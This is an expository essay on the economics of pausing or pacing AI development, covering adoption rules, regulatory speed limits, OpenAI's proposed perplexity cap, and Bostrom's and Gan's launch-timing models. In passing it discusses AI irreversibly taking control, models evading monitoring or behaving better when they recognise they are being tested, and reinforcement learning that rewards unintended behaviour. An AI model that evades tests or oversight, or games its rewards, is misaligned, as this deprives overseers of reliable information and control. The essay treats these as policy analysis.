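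Society's decision is similar if the first launch would fix the design for a long time. For example, if people could never correct the aims of the first very powerful AI system, they would have a reason to wait for better designs. That reason would be stronger the faster they expected designs to improve. It would largely disappear if they could keep improving the system after launching it.

In other respects, society's position is very different from the firm's. A single firm can wait while others pay to improve AI, but if everyone waits, there may be fewer customers to pay for the improvements. The firm can lose only what it spends, and it can replace an outdated system at a price. The model also leaves out harm to others and treats competition only as an added cost of delay, although both are central to the public debate.

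Progress is also always good for Tewari's firm because better AI makes its product more useful, but for society, a more capable technology may be more dangerous. If a year of progress raised the value of success from 100 to 110 and left the risk at 10 percent, launching a year later would be worth 99 instead of 90. If the same progress doubled the risk to 20 percent, launching later would be worth only 88, which is worse than launching immediately.

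## Learning by waiting and learning by using

The firm in Tewari's model can learn about AI from a pilot. Society may also need to use a technology to find out what it does. In the launch example, people got the test result just by waiting one period. If they can discover the dangers only through use, a delay that stops use also stops learning, and waiting has no quasi-option value.

### Learning as time passes

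Acemoglu and Lensman assume people learn simply because time passes. The planner in their model grows more optimistic each year that passes without a disaster, and she adopts the new technology gradually in case some sectors cannot switch back. The published version (2024) gives a rule for when each sector should switch.

Let p be the planner's estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year. In their main example, she should switch a sector to the new technology when

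Q_N − Q_O > p × λ × η × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (D − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are the sector's output with the old and the new technology, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. D is the annual damage after a disaster, as a multiple of the sector's output, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the annual chance of a disaster after which the sector cannot switch back, multiplied by what the sector would then lose forever.

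Acemoglu and Lensman set p at 20 percent to begin with and the average wait for a disaster, if one is coming, at 20 years. Half of the sectors could not switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and people discount the future at 4 percent. The formula then gives these shares of sectors that should use the new technology, as long as no disaster has happened:

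| Year | Estimated chance that a disaster is coming | Share using it, if it grows by 2.6% a year | Share using it, if it grows by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates, so the curve is convex. Expected damage is proportional to p, so each time p halves, the planner can accept roughly twice as much damage. The fall from 5 to 3 percent therefore allows adoption in far more sectors than the fall from 20 to 13 percent.

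The faster-growing technology starts to spread earlier, but after about 22 years it should be in fewer sectors than the slower one, because the damage grows with the technology's output. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a permanent annual loss that starts at 1 and grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of about 71. If the loss grows by 3.8 percent a year, its present value is 500. Switching a year earlier gains only one year's extra output, which is small compared with such a loss.

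The paradox depends on a discount rate barely above the growth rate. With a discount rate of 6 percent instead of 4, the same formula gives full adoption after about 24 years for the faster technology and 31 for the slower one. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth favours faster adoption if the damage is smaller than the technology's output. But if people don't know how large the damage will be, any chance that it is large justifies a longer delay.

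Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. If firms counted only the square root of D, treating damage of five times output as 2.2 times, the slower technology would reach every sector in about 30 years instead of 43. Companies may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax slows adoption everywhere without changing the order, so it may be better to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a fixed date.

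For the first 18 years of the example, no sector uses the slower-growing technology, yet the planner's estimate of the danger falls from 20 to 9 percent. The source of her learning is not obvious. Acemoglu and Lensman say that people can gradually recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption. They leave to future work the possibility that use itself teaches people about the danger.

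### Learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that society learns about harms by using the technology. His model has two periods, and the chance of detecting a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses the technology.

Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 3. Ignoring discounting, a planner who expects to learn nothing should use it only if the chance of harm is below one-third. Now suppose the first period of use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and she can then stop using it and reverse its effects. At a 40 percent chance of harm, full use loses her 0.2 on average in the first period. In the second period she continues only if the technology is harmless, which gains 0.6 on average. She should therefore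 try it, and the same is true at any chance of harm up to 50 percent.

If a decision-maker cannot reverse the use of a technology, the prospect of learning makes an optimist more cautious and can make a pessimist bolder. At a 25 percent risk, someone who would otherwise have adopted the technology everywhere should use it in only three-quarters of the economy at first. At a 36 percent risk, someone who would otherwise have rejected it should try it in about 44 percent of the economy.

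Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people can discover harms without using the technology. An optimist in his table is someone who would adopt the technology if she expected to learn nothing.

| | Learning from use | Learning in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Use is reversible | More use now | No change |
| Use is irreversible | Less use now for an optimist, possibly more for a pessimist | Less use now for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

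How the planner learns about a technology can change how much she should use it, even if her chance of detecting a harm is the same. When the risk is 25 percent and use is irreversible, three-quarters adoption gives her a 75 percent chance of detecting a harm. If a laboratory offered the same chance, she should not use the technology at all in the first period.

Laboratory tests work well for medicines and building materials, which behave much the same in use as they do in the lab. Gans thinks they work less well for technologies that change how people behave. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but have broad effects once millions of people use it. He also recommends funding several designs, because finding a harm is less useful when there is no alternative. Military priorities once led the nuclear industry to settle on reactor designs that were not the safest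 or most efficient available.

His case for faster adoption is strongest for harms that people can survive and correct. His examples are lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. If the first sign of danger kills everyone, nobody can learn from it. In his model, people also learn little from cautious trials. If a tenth of the economy uses the technology without incident, a 25 percent estimate of the risk falls only to 23 percent. If the danger appears only at a much larger scale, a small trial may reveal nothing.

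### Speed limits

Regulators also face companies that know more than they do and want to move faster. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a firm that learns only by developing its technology. Suppose the next step would be worth 10 to society if the technology is safe and −10 if it is dangerous, and the firm would receive the full benefit but bear only half of the harm. Development stops being worthwhile for society once the chance of danger exceeds 50 percent, but the firm will continue until it exceeds 67 percent.

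As long as no accident happens, the firm may stay just optimistic enough to keep taking steps that society would refuse. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. They show that losses can be unlimited under a tax alone, because the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn. A hard quota limits the losses. Below the quota, the firm should pay no extra tax for each further step, so that it stays as responsive as possible to what it learns.

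Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning from use with learning from time. Both may be necessary, since some side effects become visible only after many people have used a technology for years. At each date t, the firm chooses a level of development or use, which it can never reduce afterwards. An adaptive speed limit is a series of caps on that level:

L₁ ≤ L₂ ≤ … ≤ L_T

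The firm may choose any level up to the current cap without charge, but nothing above it. The regulator sets each cap at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself, given what she has learned so far. She can raise the next cap quickly if early use goes well, or leave the cap unchanged if it goes badly.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no system of taxes, subsidies or quotas gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, whatever the firm learns and however much keener it is than society. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, she can do no better than have it follow the path she would choose herself. The speed limit always does at least as well as that path. A firm that goes right up to the caps follows the path exactly, and one that stays below them must have a reason, such as bad news or the chance of learning more. Since the firm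 cares more about the gains and less about the harm than society does, society benefits from this restraint at least as much as the firm does.

Some other rules offer the same guarantee, such as one with the same caps and a subsidy for firms that reach them. But the regulator would later want to cancel the subsidy, because without it a firm that received bad news would stop early. Under a speed limit she has no payments to cancel, and each cap is the one she would choose at the time. If there are finitely many levels of technology, the speed limit is the only rule that both offers the best guarantee and never gives her a reason to replace it. She can therefore keep to it without binding herself in advance, which matters because future governments can usually change the rules.

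The guarantee does not protect society from the regulator's mistakes. She starts with a single probability that the technology is dangerous, and if that estimate is badly wrong, her caps will be too. She must also share society's preferences and be able to enforce the caps. The model includes only one firm, so no foreign rival can overtake it while it waits, and this firm is always at least as keen as society to expand use of the technology. If fear of lawsuits made the firm too cautious, a cap would not help. The model also assumes that nobody can scale the technology back, which makes going too fast more harmful.

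### Was the 2023 pause premature?

The open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the request seems premature in hindsight. They argue that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm, and that building them has taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers.

This is evidence against the prediction that the next few systems would cause a catastrophe. It also supports Gans's view that people learn from use. But a good result doesn't show that the risk was worth taking. Nobody would have survived a sufficiently bad result to learn from it, and even a launch with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe avoids one nine times out of ten.

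Three years without a disaster may also be weak evidence about future danger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, three such years would lower the estimated chance of a disaster only from 20 percent to about 18. The evidence is even weaker if the danger comes from systems far more capable than any that people have already used. No one knows, either, what researchers would have discovered during a six-month pause.

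Koh and Sanguanmoo made their remark in a version dated June 2026. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. This suggests that a company that keeps building can also learn that it should stop temporarily.

### Limits on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed something close to an adaptive limit. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on a level of capability and not go beyond it until they can better understand and monitor AI. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, made a broader case in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and these limits could rise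 as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text after its initial training, with lower scores being better. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be.

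Like the caps in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, these limits would rise as people learn. Both proposals allow development to continue below the cap, so people could keep learning from use while they wait. OpenAI's emphasis on monitoring makes sense because developers who cannot tell what their systems are doing will learn little from using them.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator acts for society, whereas OpenAI wants common standards to be agreed by developers, who have a motive to go too fast. The company says its September pause hurt its competitive position and that it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards. The proposal is also much less definite. Pachocki set no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out, and the proposal has no deadline like the one in Gan's model.

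Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches them to solve problems and carry out tasks.

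The Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from IT之家, gives his main examples. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure. A limit might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can train a model to earn rewards in ways its developers did not intend.

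OpenAI's history supports the first objection. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A regulatory cap set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

Pachocki had already acknowledged this weakness and proposed using perplexity alongside other measures, so Kaplan's argument is most damaging to a limit based on perplexity alone. But the argument also reveals a demanding assumption in Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem, that the regulator can observe and cap what makes the technology dangerous. If she caps something else, a firm can comply and still increase the danger.

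Waiting can also make the next advance larger. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites Kaplan's point that laboratories held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models. The models' abilities might then jump when the limit rises, leaving people less chance to learn from gradual use.

Kaplan instead suggests combining benchmarks that test models after all their training, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the laboratories. He also wants developers to wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. Tests of evasion measure the danger more directly than perplexity does, but a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested as their perplexity falls, so the tests may become less informative just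 as the models become more dangerous.

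## How long to wait when delay makes the technology safer

In the launch example, one period of repair halved the risk, and then people launched. Real research could continue for decades, so people have to decide when to stop and launch. Another year of work may make the launch safer, but during that year people remain exposed to every danger the technology could have removed.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk, such as the risk of nuclear war or an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as a situation lasts. Step risk comes from making a transition, and people face it once, however fast they make the transition. A delay always adds state risk, but it lowers step risk only if people use the time well.

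McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a year of alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would lower the risk from superintelligence by one percentage point. By comparison, all natural state risks together total about one in a million per year, so they are no reason to hurry. Human-made dangers are a better reason, especially those from future technologies such as synthetic biology, which people would have to face without the help of a safe superintelligence.

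### The simplest timing rule

Bostrom credits a minimal timing model to Damon Binder, who published it in 2021. In this model, humanity has a good future if it survives until the technology is launched and the launch succeeds. Let h be the annual chance of extinction without the technology, and p the chance that a launch would end in catastrophe. Waiting raises the chance of success, 1 − p, but lowers the chance of surviving until the launch. People should therefore wait as long as the annual growth rate of 1 − p is greater than h.

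Suppose research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year, at a continuous rate r. The chance of success then grows at a rate of r × p / (1 − p), which equals h when

p = h / (h + r)

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year and the annual chance of extinction is 0.1 percent, people should launch when the risk reaches about 1 percent. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, that takes 38 years and raises the chance of a good future from 50 to 95 percent. If the annual chance of extinction is 1 percent, they should launch after 17 years, at a risk of about 9 percent. A government that fears for its own survival may use the 1 percent figure, and so launch earlier than would be best for humanity.

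If research doesn't make the technology safer, r is 0 and the formula gives 1, so people should launch at any risk short of certain catastrophe. This is because the rule counts only the chance of reaching a safe future, not the centuries that people might live through before some other disaster killed them.

### Counting the lives of people now alive

Bostrom's own model does count the time before a launch, but only for people who are already alive, a restriction that many people reject. Their annual death rate is m₀ before a launch and m₁ after a successful one. With his life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fraction g each year, then r = −ln(1 − g), and the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt). The number of years a person can expect to live if the launch comes at time t is

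E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance of success and by the 1,400 years that success would bring.

To find the best launch date, consider waiting a moment longer. At an annual rate, the safer launch adds r × p / m₁ years to her life expectancy, and the waiting time itself adds 1. Against this, she has a chance m₀ of dying before the launch and losing (1 − p) / m₁ years. The gain and the loss are equal when

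r × p / m₁ + 1 = m₀ × (1 − p) / m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk is already at or below p*, people should launch immediately. With no safety progress, p* is 97 percent, the threshold Bostrom found for choosing between launching now and never launching.

| Annual fall in risk | Launch at or below a risk of | Wait if the risk starts at 10% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 90% |
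|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 26 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 0.1 years | 7.3 years | 9.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.7 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the starting risk is 50 percent, the optimal wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8 percent a year. The wait is shorter if progress is faster, because the risk soon becomes low, and also if progress is slower, because waiting achieves too little. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, for example, the first year of delay lowers it by only half a percentage point. In that year 2.5 percent of people die, half of whom an immediate launch would have saved, so the delay is expected to lose more than twice as many lives as it saves.

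When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, waiting 9.4 years raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. About a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch, according to the model.

Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5 percent of the world's population dies each year, which is too high. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.8 percent a year, less than a third of that. He chose 2.5 percent to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, but in a fairly young population most of the deaths come late in those 40 years. If the death rate stayed at 0.8 percent, the best wait would be nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the technology would launch when the risk had fallen to 6 percent. The death rate will rise as people age, so on his other assumptions the best wait is between those two figures.

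### Discounting, better lives and caution

The basic model gives every year of life equal value, however far in the future. Bostrom also considers people who value later years less. If they discount the future at a rate ρ, the risk at which to launch becomes (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r). If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 percent lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3.

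Discounting matters far more when safety progress is slow. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the 1,400 years of life from a successful launch are worth only about 33 years today, and the 40 years under the status quo are worth about 18. Success is then worth less than twice as much as the status quo, so the highest risk worth taking in a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

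A successful launch might also make life better. If each year after it is twice as good as a year now, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7, and the launch takes place at 25 percent risk. Further improvements shorten the wait by less and less. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people should wait 3.6 years and launch at 34 percent risk, because a failed launch would lose that infinitely good life too. In such cases discounting favours an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

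Bostrom then adds aversion to risk over years of life, using the same kind of utility function that Jones used for consumption. Studies in health economics suggest a value of about 0.26 for γ, which lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to about 8.4 and lowers the risk at launch to 21 percent. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't change the overall pattern of results. He uses values of γ only up to 0.35, but his conclusion also holds at 0.8, where the wait is only about 12 years.

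Changes in people's risk of dying during the wait can matter more. If near-superhuman AI helped people make new weapons and doubled the death rate, the 9.4-year wait in the basic model would fall to 4.3 years. An effective treatment for ageing would lengthen the wait, because people could hold out for a safer launch with little risk of dying first.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far research has made the same proportional progress every year. Bostrom expects it to speed up once people have a system ready to launch. Until then, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors and must guess how it will work. Afterwards they can examine the system itself, try to make it fail under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own research. He imagines a few weeks or months of very fast progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then a long slowdown as the tractable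 problems run out.

Suppose the finished system carries a 20 percent risk, which researchers halve in the first year but then reduce by only 5 percent a year. In the basic model, people should pause for exactly one year. While the risk is halving annually, they should launch only if it is below 3.4 percent, and it stays above that throughout the first year. When progress slows, the threshold rises to 32 percent. The risk is then 10 percent, so they should launch.

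In this example, people would also benefit from getting the system sooner. If research done before the system exists lowers the risk by only 5 percent a year, each year of preparation loses more lives than it saves. Bostrom sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means moving quickly until the system is ready and then being prepared to pause before full deployment. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

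Bostrom's advice depends on developers being able to pause after finishing a system and before deploying it. Most of his calculations leave out the danger during that pause, when the developers might lose control of the system or a rival might steal it. A developer also needs a lead over its competitors to pause alone, and Bostrom notes that such leads are now a few months. That might cover the phase of very fast progress, but not the year after it.

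### From a launch date to a policy

In these models, people know how dangerous the system is and how quickly it is becoming safer, so they can choose a launch date in advance. In Bostrom's last model, they don't know the initial risk, but learn about it from tests as research reduces it. The risk starts at 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, all equally likely. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, people test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

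The average risk is 50 percent at the start and 40 percent by the first test. The estimate then falls to 24 percent if the system passes and rises to 64 percent if it fails. A fixed launch date can't change with the results, so people need a policy that gives a decision for each set of results. Under such a policy, they launch early if the system keeps passing and continue the repairs if it keeps failing.

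Such tests can separate terrible systems from tolerable ones, but they rarely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. Testing raises expected utility in Bostrom's scenarios by allowing an earlier launch or a safer one. The gains are small, partly because he assumes that tests are infrequent and insensitive. He also assumes that the system doesn't behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

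### When going slowly adds risk

Delay can also keep people in a dangerous stage of development for longer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) criticises models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. If any existing technology is dangerous, a society that stops developing keeps that danger indefinitely.

Suppose a society takes 20 years to get through a stage in which engineered viruses exist but there is no good defence against them, and the chance of extinction is 0.5 percent a year. The total risk is about 10 percent. At half the speed, the stage lasts 40 years and the total risk is 18 percent. Each invention made along the way carries the same step risk at either speed, unless haste makes it more dangerous.

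In a 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave a second reason why growth would reduce risk in the long run. Richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety, as in Jones's model. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

Haste can make inventions more dangerous. If doubling the rate of experiments more than doubles the annual danger from them, faster growth adds step risk. In that case there may be a best speed, which is above zero whenever there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that speed could easily be high.

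Their argument is strongest against slowing everything down, because the acceleration they studied in 2024 affects all sectors equally, including those that produce vaccines and other protection. Delaying one dangerous technology while safety research continued would still prolong the state risks that technology could have ended, but it would not delay other ways of ending them.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

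Governments have to set rules without knowing how fast research will reduce the danger. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI, described four options for the United States in *How to pace the US frontier*:

- Companies temporarily stop improving their most advanced models and use all their computing power to serve customers.
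- Companies devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, which they must publish.
- Companies may use AI to help with AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Independent assessors estimate the danger from each company, which must stay below a limit such as a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month.

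The AI Futures Project thinks the last option would be best if the assessors were competent, because it slows companies only when that makes them safer. It admits that a 1 percent risk is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. The project also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, which limits how long the United States could delay alone.

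Gan's model tests these proposals with a regulator that promises to limit both monthly risk and delay. It covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project supplied the main figures "for the sake of example". At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and AI has a 75 percent chance of irreversibly taking control. Under the risk limit, that chance is about 40 percent.

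Gan's main policy is to learn first and then catch up. For 12 months, the laboratory stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then develops the same models on the original schedule, shifted back a year. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after the year's delay this development takes only an eighth of the laboratory's computing power instead of half. The laboratory uses the rest for safety research.

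Both promises hold under this policy as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as expected. At exactly 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have gotten from AI services over five years. They lose all of the value from the first two years, because the laboratory serves nobody until development ends in month 30.

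A regulator who is sure that safety research will be as productive as expected can choose a policy that withholds less from customers. The laboratory spends seven and a half months on safety alone, then divides its computing power between safety, development and customers. The chance of catastrophe is again about 8 percent, but customers lose only 4.1 percent of five years' services. Better evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be valuable even if it didn't make any model safer.

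These are all scenario values, not forecasts. The ceiling is also weaker than it may sound. Gan sets it at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, or nearly 5 percent in total. Companies that stayed at that limit for the full 30 months would together have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The policies do much better only because the risk stays well below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on total risk would protect people more directly.

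### Pause early or late?

Gan also examined when a single 12-month pause would do the most good. In his scenario, pausing at the very beginning and moving the computing power from development to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. No later pause does better, because researchers can use what they learn early to make every later model safer, and the first models are the least dangerous to keep running during that research.

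This seems to conflict with Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause late. The best time to pause depends on whether early lessons still apply to later systems. If research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what people learn at the beginning is useless by then, it is best to pause after about nine months. But even then, the later pause leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause, so the timing makes little difference.

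Waiting too long to pause is a much worse mistake in this scenario, because three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. With the main assumptions, a pause that starts after about month 17 is too late to help, because the laboratory already has a very dangerous model and little of the danger still lies ahead for new safety knowledge to reduce. The AI Futures Project also wants most of the delay to come late, when smarter AI can help with the research. Regulators who try to follow that advice but misjudge how advanced the models are may lose most of the benefit.

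### Does time buy safety?

Gan's figures can't show that delay reduces risk, because he based his estimate of how productive safety research would be on the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. He interpreted this as the effect of a one-year pause, which implies that research removes 8.3 percent of the remaining danger each month, or nearly two-thirds in a year. If research worked that well, the optimal wait in Bostrom's basic model would be more than three years.

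If safety research achieves nothing in Gan's model, requiring minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety makes development take a year longer and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The rule against using recent models for research raises it by 16.8 points. Both rules increase the risk because they keep dangerous models in use for longer without making them safer.

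What people do during a pause matters as much as its length. In the main scenario, the early 12-month pause leaves a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the computing power freed from development goes to safety research. If all of that computing power goes to customers instead, as in the AI Futures Project's first option, safety research advances less than a quarter as fast, and the same formula puts the chance of catastrophe at about 57 percent.

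Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, made the case for restraint in a 2026 essay. He argues that safety research takes time, and that if people build the next system before they know how to make it safe, they may all die. He thinks AI can do much of the research but will need time too. In his view, people who accept that some realistic futures require a slowdown, but still reject one, are in effect planning to die in those futures.

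Carlsmith answers Bostrom with a rough calculation. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, a delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by a minimum amount each year. That minimum is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, and it is lower the more future generations count. Carlsmith expects research to lower the risk by that much for at least a few years. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, delay stays worthwhile until the risk is down to about 10 percent with the highest minimum, or about 1 percent with the lowest.

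This also counts against supporters of a pause who would continue it until they had something like a formal proof of safety, a position Carlsmith criticises. People should launch once another year of research no longer lowers the risk by more than the delay adds, even if the technology is still dangerous.

Opponents of a pause doubt that safety research would make much progress during one. They argue that engineers make complicated systems safe by building them, finding faults and correcting them, and that researchers confined to old models cannot find the faults of new ones. Before 2020, when there were no powerful general-purpose language models to study, much of the work on AI safety was theoretical, and these critics think little of it has proved useful. They add that the same research often makes a model both safer and more capable, so a government would struggle to pause work on capabilities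 without also pausing work on safety.

This is a good argument against a long, early freeze on research. It is much weaker against the kind of pause Bostrom recommends, in which researchers can experiment on the new system before anyone deploys it. The historical comparison is also imperfect, because the field was small then, and its slow progress may have been due as much to a shortage of people and money as to a lack of models. But the critics are right that safety and capability are hard to separate. The AI Futures Project accepts this, which is why it wants companies to publish their safety research. A company gains little from secretly working on capability if its competitors can read the results.

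The critics' other main worry is that developers could make a sudden leap when a pause ends, as they might when a limit on perplexity rises. If chips keep improving at their past rate, the same money will buy about 16 times as much computing power after ten years. Bostrom and Carlsmith both list such an "overhang" among the dangers of a pause.

Growing computing power can also make a pause safer, however. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing, because the laboratory restarts with more computing power and moves through the most dangerous stages faster. He assumes that a faster advance doesn't make each step more dangerous. If the critics are right that it does, the same acceleration could make the pause harmful. A gradual restart with a limit on risk at each stage would reduce this danger.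 Carlsmith favours lasting rules of that kind over a single pause after which the race resumes.

A pause may also move the work to less careful companies or countries, so the risk to humanity could rise even as the risk from the leading developer's own system fell. Carlsmith agrees that this is a serious problem, but he doubts that rivals must always race. Suppose each of two countries puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent if it wins a race to superintelligence, 60 percent if the other wins, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If one expects the other to race, it has a reason to race too. If it expects the other to hold back, racing would raise the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, so it will probably hold back as well.

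Either pattern can therefore sustain itself, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Carlsmith recognises that a government may not believe in the danger at all, in which case it will race regardless of what its rival does. The other countries can then wait only as long as their lead lasts, and they benefit from waiting only if their research makes the system safer before that government catches up.

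## Who bears the cost of delay

A delay that makes the launch safer helps everyone who lives to see it, but some people will die while they wait. How much those deaths count against the delay depends on whose welfare matters. On a person-affecting view, we count only people who exist or who will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, we also count possible future lives, and there could be enough of them to outweigh everyone now alive.

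### Lives that might exist

On the impersonal view, delay at first appears to cause an enormous loss. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has roughly 10¹³ stars, and if each supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. Every second of delay in settling these stars would prevent more than ten trillion lives. If computers could run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

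Bostrom nonetheless concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, should care much more about safety than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while realistic delays last for years or decades. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of that future. Avoiding that delay would be worth about as much as reducing the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point.

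Some of the loss from delay is permanent, because the expansion of the universe keeps moving galaxies out of reach. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) estimates this loss at about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, waiting a century would lose as much in expectation as adding 1 in 50 million to the risk of extinction.

The loss from delay is this small only if the delay ends. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes anything that permanently and drastically limits what intelligent life from Earth can achieve, even if it kills nobody. A permanent ban on a technology needed to settle other stars would qualify. A ten-year pause with a 1 percent chance of becoming permanent would therefore be about as bad as an extra 1 percent risk of extinction. Other dangers during a delay also matter far more than the lost galaxies. If the annual chance of extinction without the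 technology is 0.1 percent, the expected loss from that risk is five million times as large as the loss of those galaxies.

### Speeding progress up or changing where it leads

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* offers a more general way to compare speed with safety. He plots the value humanity produces at each moment, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Advancing all progress by a year shifts the whole curve a year to the left.

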